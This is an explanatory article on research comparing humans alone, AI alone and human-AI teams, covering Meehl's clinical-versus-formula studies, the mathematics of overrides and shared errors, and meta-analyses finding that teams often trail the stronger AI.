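# Studies in which AI alone outperforms human-AI teams

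## What is compared, and where the question came from

Research on human-AI collaboration compares how well a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system do a task together with how well each does it alone. The tasks range from diagnosing patients to spotting fake hotel reviews. People often do better with an AI's help than without it, but still worse than the AI alone. This pattern is common enough to have become a subject of its own. In a 2024 randomised trial, for instance, doctors using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored lower on diagnostic cases than GPT-4 did unaided. This seems odd, because the doctors knew medicine and could in principle have matched GPT-4's score by copying its answers.

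### Three conditions and two standards

A study needs three conditions to detect this pattern. A person does the task without the AI (human alone), the AI does it without a person (AI alone), and a person and the AI produce one answer together (the combination). In the combination, the AI nearly always makes a suggestion and the person decides. All three conditions must use the same cases, or at least equally hard ones, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in how hard the cases were.

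*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, meaning that it pools the results of many earlier studies. It uses two standards to judge human-AI combinations. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the human alone. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

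Suppose that people score 70 on a test, the AI scores 85, and people with the AI score 80. Researchers who compare the 80 with the 70 will report, correctly, that the AI helped. Researchers who compare it with the 85 will report, also correctly, that adding a person cost five points. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two real cases from a single research team, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for both tasks:

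| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Combination | Against the human alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 85 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images (% correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The hotel reviews show augmentation without synergy. The birds show both, and there the people were better than the AI to begin with.

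Which standard matters depends on the choice being made. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, using the AI alone is not an option, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system should look at augmentation. If the hospital is free to let the AI answer alone, it could have the AI's 85, so it needs some other reason to choose the combination's 80.

Many studies cannot show whether there is synergy because they never tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude such studies. They add that experiments with generative AI seldom measure performance at all, and that those that do tend to report only the human alone and the combination. Comparing against the unaided person suits the original aim of augmentation, an idea that Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces to a 1962 report by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to increase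 what a person could do. But if a study reports only that doctors' scores rose from 70 to 80 with AI, neither readers nor the people running the system can tell whether the AI alone would have scored 60 or 85. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro remarks that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The article recommends a randomised test of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

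### How researchers score the conditions

Accuracy, the share of cases answered correctly, is the simplest measure, but it misleads when one outcome is rare. If 10 of 100 scans show a cancer, a reader who calls every scan healthy is 90% accurate but misses every cancer. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader flags (0% for this reader), and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader clears (100%). An AI that finds 9 of the 10 cancers and clears 81 of the 90 healthy scans is also 90% accurate, but its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

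If a doctor joins that AI and the team catches the tenth cancer but raises nine more false alarms, sensitivity rises to 100%, specificity falls to 80%, and accuracy drops from 90% to 82%. The doctor has made the results less accurate overall but prevented a missed cancer, and whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own results. Where rare errors are very serious, they write, it may be worth keeping people in the process even though the AI is more accurate on average, provided that the people catch those errors.

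Pooling results from studies that use different scales requires a common unit, often Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), reduced slightly because small samples exaggerate such differences. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 10 points and each condition has 20 scores, the combination beats the human alone by one standard deviation, or 10 points, which the correction reduces to g = 0.98. The combination trails the AI alone by 5 points, which gives g = −0.49.

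Both numbers are estimates, since another 20 participants would have produced slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. The interval for the gain over the human alone runs from about 0.32 to 1.64, which is entirely above zero. The interval for the loss against the AI alone runs from about −1.12 to 0.14, which includes zero. A study of this size would therefore show that the AI helped people but leave it uncertain whether the team did worse than the AI alone, even though both effects were built into the data. Small studies are better at detecting augmentation than a modest loss of this kind because the gap between the team and the human alone is usually wider.

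### Clinicians against formulas

The comparison is much older than modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. His formula only counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier ones, favoured each man's success on parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also predicted success or failure on parole, using their own impressions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.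 They also made no prediction for many of the men, while the formula covered everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 comparisons of this sort in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. His main rule was that clinician and formula should work from the same data, though in several of the studies the clinician had more. In one, counsellors predicting students' college grades had test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only two numbers, an aptitude score and the high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Grove and Meehl write that the formula equalled or beat the clinician in every study, once a statistical error was found in the only one that Meehl had credited to the clinicians.

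Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. Group the cases by their recorded data, so that everyone in a group looks the same on paper, and let q be the share of a group in which the outcome (say, a new offence) occurs. A method that uses only the recorded data must give the whole group one prediction, p. Under the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, each case costs (p − 1)² if the outcome occurs and p² if it does not. The average cost for the group is therefore

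q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nobody can reduce the last term, which reflects how unpredictable the group is. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the prediction p equals the group's actual rate q. If 80% of a group reoffend, a forecaster who says 60% adds 0.04 to the average squared error, however good the reasons seemed. A formula estimates q directly by counting past cases.

The argument is sound, but it has two limits. A formula relies on past rates, so its estimates become less accurate when the population changes. A person may also know something that is missing from the recorded data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who has seen the cast will make a better prediction that week than the formula. Meehl accepted this, but replied that one can count how often clinicians are right when they announce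 such an exception, and that it is better to ignore them if they are still less accurate than the formula. He therefore closed by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word".

### Experts who are given the formula's answer

Meehl compared the human alone with the formula alone. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed a wider set of arrangements, including one that closely resembles today's human-AI teams. In that arrangement, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe it in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), the clinician is told what the formula predicts and can "improve" on it. Citing Sawyer and two experiments, they write that this did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tried it.

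Both experiments resemble current studies of human-AI teams. Lewis Goldberg (1968) gave experts a simple rule for using a personality questionnaire to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and when experts had access to it, their judgements were less valid than the rule's predictions. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen (1986) used the same design with baseball. They asked participants which candidate had won a Most Valuable Player award and told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won in 70% of the questions. Always following the rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer than 14 whether they knew a lot about baseball or little, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues concede that the number of settings is small.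 Two experiments with one simple rule each are weak evidence for a general law, but they show that people using a tool can do worse than the tool alone, even when it is far simpler than any current AI.

Much more evidence compares human judgment alone with a formula alone. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies. In an earlier summary of the same project, Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the clinician was better in 8. The clinicians had extra information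 in most of the 136 studies and never had less. Their experience and training made little difference.

Practitioners often replied that the comparison was artificial because in real life they used both methods. Grove and Meehl answered that a dental school cannot both admit and reject an applicant when the equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts the opposite. This seems right, and it also applies to a doctor and an AI that disagree about a diagnosis. When they agree, the doctor doesn't change the answer, so this kind of team can do better or worse than the AI alone only in cases where the doctor departs from the AI's answer.

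### How today's AI differs from the formulas

Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, showed that the old formulas could beat clinical intuition even when every factor had the same weight. But they could not observe anything, so a person had to look at the patient or the slide and write down a number. In a 1972 study that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then untreatable, on nine features and also gave an overall judgement of severity. The overall judgement had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had observed useful information but combined it poorly, so the obvious division of labour was to have people make the observations and a formula combine them.

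Current systems blur that division because they take in scans, free text and whole patient records, and, as Recht notes, the range of material a machine can process keeps growing. When the AI has access to everything the doctor sees, the doctor loses the information advantage that clinicians had in most of the older studies. A language model also gives an argument with its answer, and people may respond to an argument quite differently than to a bare score. The tasks have changed too. Much of the older work involved predicting what individuals, such as parolees, would do far in the future, which nobody does well, whereas a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't. For these reasons, the older findings are better treated as a precedent than as a forecast of how doctors will do with a language model.

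### Decisions and open-ended work

Meehl limited his comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and left open-ended ones to the clinician. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly distinguish decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each reach a complete answer, and only one can be used. In a creation task, each can do part of the work. For example, someone designing a poster can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI.

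The type of task also affects the scoring. A decision about a scan is right or wrong once the biopsy comes back, while the quality of a poster depends on the raters' taste, which varies. Some open-ended tasks do have right answers, however. When a doctor writes a diagnosis in free text, examiners can mark it and the AI's free text against the same key. This makes the comparison with the AI alone nearly as clean as in a multiple-choice test, and cleaner than a comparison of two posters.

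## When a team can beat its better member: the theory

A person overrides the AI when they replace its answer with a different one. The effect of overrides is easy to count on a yes-or-no question, because whenever the AI is wrong, the opposite answer is right.

### Right and wrong overrides

Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of all cases in which the person overrides it, and q the share of those overrides that are right. The person then corrects the AI in a share rq of cases and spoils a right answer in a share r(1 − q), so the team's accuracy is

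a + rq − r(1 − q) = a + r(2q − 1).

The person adds accuracy only if q, the share of overrides that are right, exceeds one half. With q fixed, overriding more often makes the gain or loss bigger but can't turn one into the other. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a matching condition for synergy. If the AI is the stronger member and the person never rejects an answer that both of them gave, the team beats both members exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

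They also tabulate seven clinical data sets in which clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer, and then decided. In one of them, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The radiologists overrode it in 29% of 1,548 decisions, and 45% of those overrides were right. The formula gives 80 + 29 × (0.90 − 1), or about 77%, which is what the radiologists scored. Arithmetic guarantees that match, so the informative number is the 45%. In a data set on bowel lesions, where the AI was less accurate than the doctors (73% against 77%), doctors overrode it in 15% of decisions, were right in 74% of those, and reached 80%.

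In four of the seven data sets the AI was the stronger member, and in all four the team scored below it. Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the clinicians deferred to the AI too little. When a clinician and the AI disagreed in these data sets, the clinician kept the original answer between 68% and 87% of the time, although the AI was right in most of the disagreements. This seems at odds with the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

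The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a missed cancer is as bad as nine false alarms, a doctor who changes the AI's "healthy" to "cancer" does more good than harm when more than one in ten of those changes is right.

### The most a perfect chooser could gain

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 75%, and that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. The person is right and the AI wrong in 0.75 × 10% = 7.5% of cases, and the AI is right and the person wrong in 0.25 × 90% = 22.5%. They therefore disagree in 30% of cases, and the person is right in a quarter of those. A person who always kept their own answer would have r = 30% and q = 25%, and the team would score 90 − 15 = 75%, the person's own accuracy.

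Someone who always chooses the right answer when the person and the AI disagree would gain 7.5 points. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, the maximum gain falls to 1.5 points. The last row of the table shows a good but imperfect chooser, who sides with the person in 80% of the disagreements where the person is right and in 20% of those where the AI is right.

| Share of all cases (%) | AI at 90% | AI at 98% |
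|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| AI right, person wrong | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Accuracy with a perfect chooser | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Accuracy with the imperfect chooser | 91.5 | 94.3 |

With the same skill at choosing between answers, a team scores 1.5 points higher than the weaker AI alone but 3.7 points lower than the stronger AI alone. This is because there are three misleading disagreements for every useful one with the weaker AI, and about sixteen with the stronger AI.

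Real teams can miss much of this gain. In the knee data, someone who always chose correctly between the radiologist's first answer and the AI's would have been right about 95% of the time, 17 percentage points above what the radiologists achieved.

### Shared errors and private information

In general, the most a perfect chooser can gain is the AI's error rate minus the share of cases in which both are wrong. If the AI's error rate is e and the person's is h, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong in a share

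eh + ρ√(e(1 − e)h(1 − h))

of cases. With the AI at 90% and the person at 75%, independent errors (ρ = 0) coincide in 2.5% of cases. At ρ = 0.3 they coincide in 6.4%, and the possible gain shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.6. At about 0.58 the person misses everything that the AI misses, and no method of choosing between their answers can improve on the AI.

Private information, by contrast, can help the team beat the AI. Suppose that half of the AI's errors, 5% of all cases, occur because the record lacks a fact, such as a drug that the patient mentioned only to the doctor. If the doctor overrides the AI only in those cases, r = 5%, q = 100%, and the team scores 95%. As in Meehl's broken leg example, the doctor is right where the AI is wrong and knows which disagreements those are.

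Measured correlations vary widely. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), people and image-recognition networks labeled 4,800 images with noise added to make them harder. The study estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 survey experiments. Prompts that asked the model to think differently from people often lowered the correlation, but made it negative in only one of 12 trials.

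These figures aren't directly comparable, because Steyvers and colleagues measured the correlation between underlying confidence scores, while Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between forecast errors. The 0.96 probably also overstates how alike the forecasters think, because two forecasters who both say 50% about an event nobody can predict will be off by the same amount whatever happens.

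### The value of a person, given the AI

Counting overrides describes what a team did. What it could have done depends on the information available to it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal, which can be any information about the true answer, such as the AI's output (A) or what the human knows (H). The value v(S) is how much the best possible use of signal S reduces the expected loss, compared with the best decision made without it. The marginal value of the AI to someone who already has H is

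v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

This measures the scope for augmentation. To find what a person can add to an AI that could act alone, swap the two:

v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A).

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define an equivalent measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* and note that it can work in either direction.

Neither quantity can be negative. Someone who has both signals can always ignore one, so the best rule that uses both does at least as well on average as the best rule that uses only one, though it can still do worse in a single case. If doctors with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they combined its answer poorly with what they knew. In Amin and colleagues' equation for squared error and similar loss functions, the gain over the unaided human equals v(A | H) minus a penalty for misuse, which measures how far the actual decisions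 were from the ideal ones. By the same algebra, the gain over the AI alone equals v(H | A) minus that penalty.

Even a competent person can add nothing to the AI's accuracy. Suppose again that the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%, and that yes and no are equally common and equally hard to get right. If the person gives only a yes or no, the team does best by siding with the AI in every disagreement, since the AI is right in three out of four of them, and so the person's answer changes nothing. The answer becomes useful once it comes with some sign of how far to trust it. If the person says "I'm sure" in 6 of the 30 disagreements per 100 cases, and is right in 5 of those 6, following the person in those cases gains 5 correct answers and loses 1, which raises accuracy by 4 percentage points.

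Even a bare answer can help when acting requires strong evidence. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, independently of each other. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, it is justified only when both flag the patient, so neither the doctor nor the AI would be useful alone.

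Guo and colleagues estimated information values in two real data sets. In the first, radiologists' reports on chest X-rays and five image models' predictions about two blood tests each added information to the other. The second came from an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, people's own judgements about 15%, and their judgements after seeing the AI's prediction about 30%. Participants who copied the AI would have kept the 65%.

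### Counting the same evidence twice

To combine two signals well, a person has to know how reliable each one is and how much evidence they share. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating one's own view and the AI's as independent when they rest on the same information. Amin and colleagues model this mistake mathematically, and in a small case of their model, the AI alone outperforms the human-AI team.

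A doctor wants to estimate a quantity that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across patients. Each test result equals the true value plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. The doctor has one result, x. The AI has x and a second result, y, and reports their average.

- The doctor's best estimate without the AI is x/2, with an average squared error of 0.50.
- The best estimate from the AI's report is (x + y)/3, with an error of 0.33.
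- A doctor who knows that the AI's report reflects two results, but takes x to be a third, estimates (x + x + y)/4, with an error of 0.375.

The doctor does better with the AI than without it, but still does worse than the AI alone, only because the doctor counts x twice. An ideal reasoner would notice that the AI already had x and would adopt its estimate unchanged.

In the full model, the outcome depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has (one half in this example). Even a weak AI helps the person when the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes the person worse when it is above that. If the person starts with one result, as in this example, no AI produces synergy once the overlap exceeds 75%. With any overlap, a sufficiently strong AI does better alone than with a person who keeps double counting, assuming that people never learn to use the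 AI better. The model leaves out other mistakes, such as ignoring good advice, but experiments with radiologists, covered in a later section, have measured belief errors of the kind it describes.

People may also not know how good the AI is, especially on a new task. Byun and Wilder ask when someone in that position can still guarantee an improvement on their own unaided forecast, knowing only that the AI's output tracks the truth to some minimum degree. If human and AI errors have a negative correlation, a cautious adjustment towards the AI always works. If the correlation is positive, a guarantee exists only when

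γ < δ × (the share of the human signal's variance that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance that the two errors might have and δ is the smallest covariance that the AI's signal might have with the truth. The guarantee is therefore easiest to get for people whose own judgement is poor, and Byun and Wilder see this as closer to automation than to complementarity.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

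One obvious remedy is for each side to state how confident it is, and for the team to follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule of this kind is safe. They assume that each member gives calibrated probabilities, so that of the cases a member puts at 80%, 80% turn out to be yes. A rule takes these probabilities and returns yes or no. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member, which is a much lower bar than synergy. The theorem states that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain, at exactly 0% or 100%. (The rule may also break that member's 50–50 ties either way, as long as it always breaks them the same way.)

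In a small example based on the construction in their proof, a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that each of 32 patients is ill. The team answers "ill" when the average of the two estimates is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | AI | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 25% | 80% | ill (wrong) |
| 1 | ill | 25% | 100% | ill |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 25% | ill (wrong) |
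| 1 | ill | 100% | 25% | ill |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | ill |

Both members are calibrated. The doctor, for instance, gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are, and gives four patients a 25% chance, and one of them is. Each member alone makes four errors and scores 87.5%, but the team makes six and scores 81%. Following the more confident member leads to the same six errors.

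The AI's 80% is correct on average for the 15 patients who receive it, but none of the three among them whom the doctor puts at 25% is ill. A calibrated probability is right on average across all the cases that receive it, but it can be far off for those in which the other member disagrees. A calibrated 100% is safe because it is right in every case. Peng and colleagues therefore see one arrangement that comes with a guarantee, in which one member decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

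Records of past cases would also solve the problem. Anyone who had seen enough pairs of estimates would notice that 25% from one member and 80% from the other always means a healthy patient, and would get all 32 right. Independent errors would solve it too, and majority votes work in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 because the voters' errors are independent. A doctor who sees an AI's probability on a screen usually doesn't have such records, or errors that are independent of the AI's.

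The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that teams usually lose, or by how much. A rule that fails in a contrived setting may do well in most real ones. The theorem also covers only fixed rules without randomness, judged by how many yes-or-no answers they get right. If they are judged by squared error instead, averaging the members' probabilities never does worse than the worst member.

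### Bounds from shared errors and self-knowledge

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate how much a team can gain from its members' confidence. Their answer depends on error correlation and on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how reliably a person or an AI is more confident when right than when wrong. They state that a team can beat its better member only if the error correlation is below a threshold, whatever rule it uses to combine answers and confidence. For two equally accurate members who do little better than guessing, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. They also state that the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the difference between the two members' sensitivity.

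The direction of these claims is plausible, but the formulas are unreliable outside a narrow range. For two members who are each 75% accurate, the general formula gives a correlation threshold of 2.25, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that this formula is exact only near 50% accuracy. If the AI is 90% accurate, the person is 75% accurate and their errors are independent, the formula for the maximum gain gives 8.3 percentage points. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would gain only 7.5.

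Their data are more useful. They formed 4,000 pairs of one person and one image classifier and used a formula to combine each pair's answers. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. The gain was 2.1 points where the two members had similar metacognitive sensitivity and 5.8 where they differed most. Because a formula combined the answers, these figures indicate the gains available to the pairs, and people who have to weigh the AI's answer themselves may gain less.

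### Several options and divided work

With more than two options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. If b is the share of overridden cases in which the AI was right, the team's accuracy is a + r(q − b), so the team beats the AI whenever q exceeds b. For example, a doctor overrides 10% of an AI's free-text diagnoses. If the doctor is right in 30% of those cases, the AI is right in 20%, and both are wrong in the rest, the team's accuracy rises by one percentage point even though most of the overrides are wrong.

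Less is known about how the other results apply to tasks with several options. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to them. Guo, Wu and Yiu state that their threshold falls as the number of options grows, and that with ten options it is a third of its value for yes-or-no tasks. Steyvers and colleagues derived a condition for tasks with many categories, but it covers when a human-machine pair beats a pair of humans and a pair of machines, not when the pair beats its own better member.

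All of these models also assume that both members answer the same question. If they divide the cases instead, the team can beat its better member without anyone having to decide who is right when they disagree. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on four fifths of cases and 70% accurate on the remaining fifth, for 90% overall. If a person takes over that fifth and is 85% accurate on it, the team's overall accuracy rises to 93%.

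*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the person decides which cases to hand over and doesn't review the results. The person can't see everything that affects the AI's performance, so they either hand over or keep all the cases that look alike to them. The paper shows that the AI that performs best on its own can be a far worse teammate than one designed for the cases it will receive. For example, if users of a flight-booking agent always book business trips themselves, its designer should optimise it for personal travel, even if that makes it worse at booking business trips. In selective automation, which a later section covers, the AI decides instead, keeping the cases it is confident about and passing the others to people.

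## Pooled results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the experiments that had scored a person alone, an AI alone and the two together, to look for a general pattern in how often teams beat their better member. Theory explains when a team can do this, but not how often real teams do, and a single experiment covers only one task and one group of people.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

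The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, drawn from three academic databases. A paper qualified if it described an original experiment in which a person and an AI did a task together, reported numerical scores for people alone, AI alone and the two combined, and gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

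On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combinations would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two. Thomas Malone, one of the three authors, told MIT Sloan that the second result was their most surprising finding.

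| Comparisons | Number of effect sizes | Against the human alone (g) | Against the better partner (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger than the human | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger than the AI | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

The overall figure averages two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, people improved a lot with its help but closed a little under 60% of the gap between their performance alone and the AI's.

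The first section included an example of each kind. The AI was 73% accurate on both the hotel reviews and the bird images, while people alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A rough calculation supports them. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. To score 69% and 90% with the AI's help, participants would have had to side with the right one about 60% of the time on the reviews and 86% on the birds. On the reviews where only one was right, always following the AI would have given the right answer 69% of the time.

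The split could also arise even if people's judgement were equally good in both cases. As the previous section showed, a person with a fixed skill at choosing between answers can improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's. The person also made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, so the better partner usually had the final say when people were stronger than the AI.

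### Tasks, explanations and divided work

The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The evidence for a loss in decision tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for synergy in creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks do better because the AI can take over the routine parts, as with the poster in the first section.

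Decisions with yes-or-no answers showed a large average loss (−0.53), while those with several categories showed a small average gain (0.11) that could be chance. In the tasks with several categories, human-AI teams beat the AI alone by 0.87 on average, which suggests that the AI was often weaker than the human. That may explain the difference better than the number of options does.

Researchers have put much effort into showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or a measure of its confidence. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 data. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance, and they show how much the particular division matters:

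- In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients' exercises, and the AI then made the assessment. It reached 93% accuracy, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input.
- In another, an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest. The pair scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
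- In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results averaged 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

The average over these experiments was positive (0.22), but with only four effect sizes the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

Few of the experiments in the 2024 paper involved generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled only experiments on generative AI, and used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. They set the rules in advance and excluded simple predictive models and "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which researchers fake the AI's output. They also no longer required an AI-alone score, so a paper could qualify with only scores for the human alone and the human-AI team.

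The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Agents then added the papers that each qualifying paper cited and the papers that cited it, and did the same for each new qualifying paper, until they had 15,495 records. One agent read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another looked for the full text of each, decided whether the paper qualified, and recorded the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They are meant to repeat the search on a schedule, so these totals will change.

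The agents that screened and read papers ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A separate auditing agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, so that it would be less likely to repeat their mistakes. It rechecked 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage:

- It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts, and the disagreements were borderline cases.
- It agreed with 83% of the decisions on full papers. The disagreements were papers whose text it could not open.
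- It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

The three researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check. The results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Even if the numbers extracted from all 30 papers were right, up to about 10% of all the papers could plausibly contain an error. Two models can also produce the same wrong reading.

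The main results resemble those from 2024. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and underperformed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most studies didn't measure the AI's performance alone. Eight of those 54 experiments were statistical outliers. Without them, the loss is 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

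In the newer data, experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 data also showed more synergy with divided work, but less augmentation (0.16 against 0.64), and only four of the 2024 effect sizes came from experiments that divided the work. The newer figures are weak evidence that dividing the work causes an improvement, because those experiments may also have differed in their tasks or participants. *AutoAnalysis* also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a p-value of 0.031 easy to get by chance. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation in the newer data, but not in the 2024 data.

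### Does the benchmark favour the AI?

Each experiment compares the team with whichever partner, human or AI, had the higher average score alone. Both scores involve some luck, and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by it. This makes the benchmark slightly too high, so a team can appear to do worse than the better partner when it doesn't.

Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the team would all average 70 in the long run, that individuals' scores have a standard deviation of 10, and that 20 people work unaided. Their average will typically differ from 70 by about 2.2 points. The benchmark is whichever is higher, their average or the AI's 70, so over many repetitions it averages 70.9, and the team appears to score 0.9 points worse, or g = −0.09. If the AI's score is just as noisy as the human average, the false deficit is about 1.3 points. But if the AI is truly five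 points better, unaided people will almost never outscore it by chance, and the bias nearly disappears.

This could explain part of the −0.23, but hardly the −0.54 in comparisons where the AI was stronger. Those comparisons always measure the team against the AI, so chance variation in unaided people's scores doesn't affect the difference. Chance can affect the AI's score, since some experiments used as few as 15 images, and an AI that is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% on so few. But participants usually get the AI's advice on those same images, so when the AI does well by chance, the team benefits too.

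In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the reviewers don't discuss this bias. They object, among other things, that average scores don't reflect rare but serious errors. One reviewer also asks for the results to be separated by which partner was stronger, because combining them hides important information.

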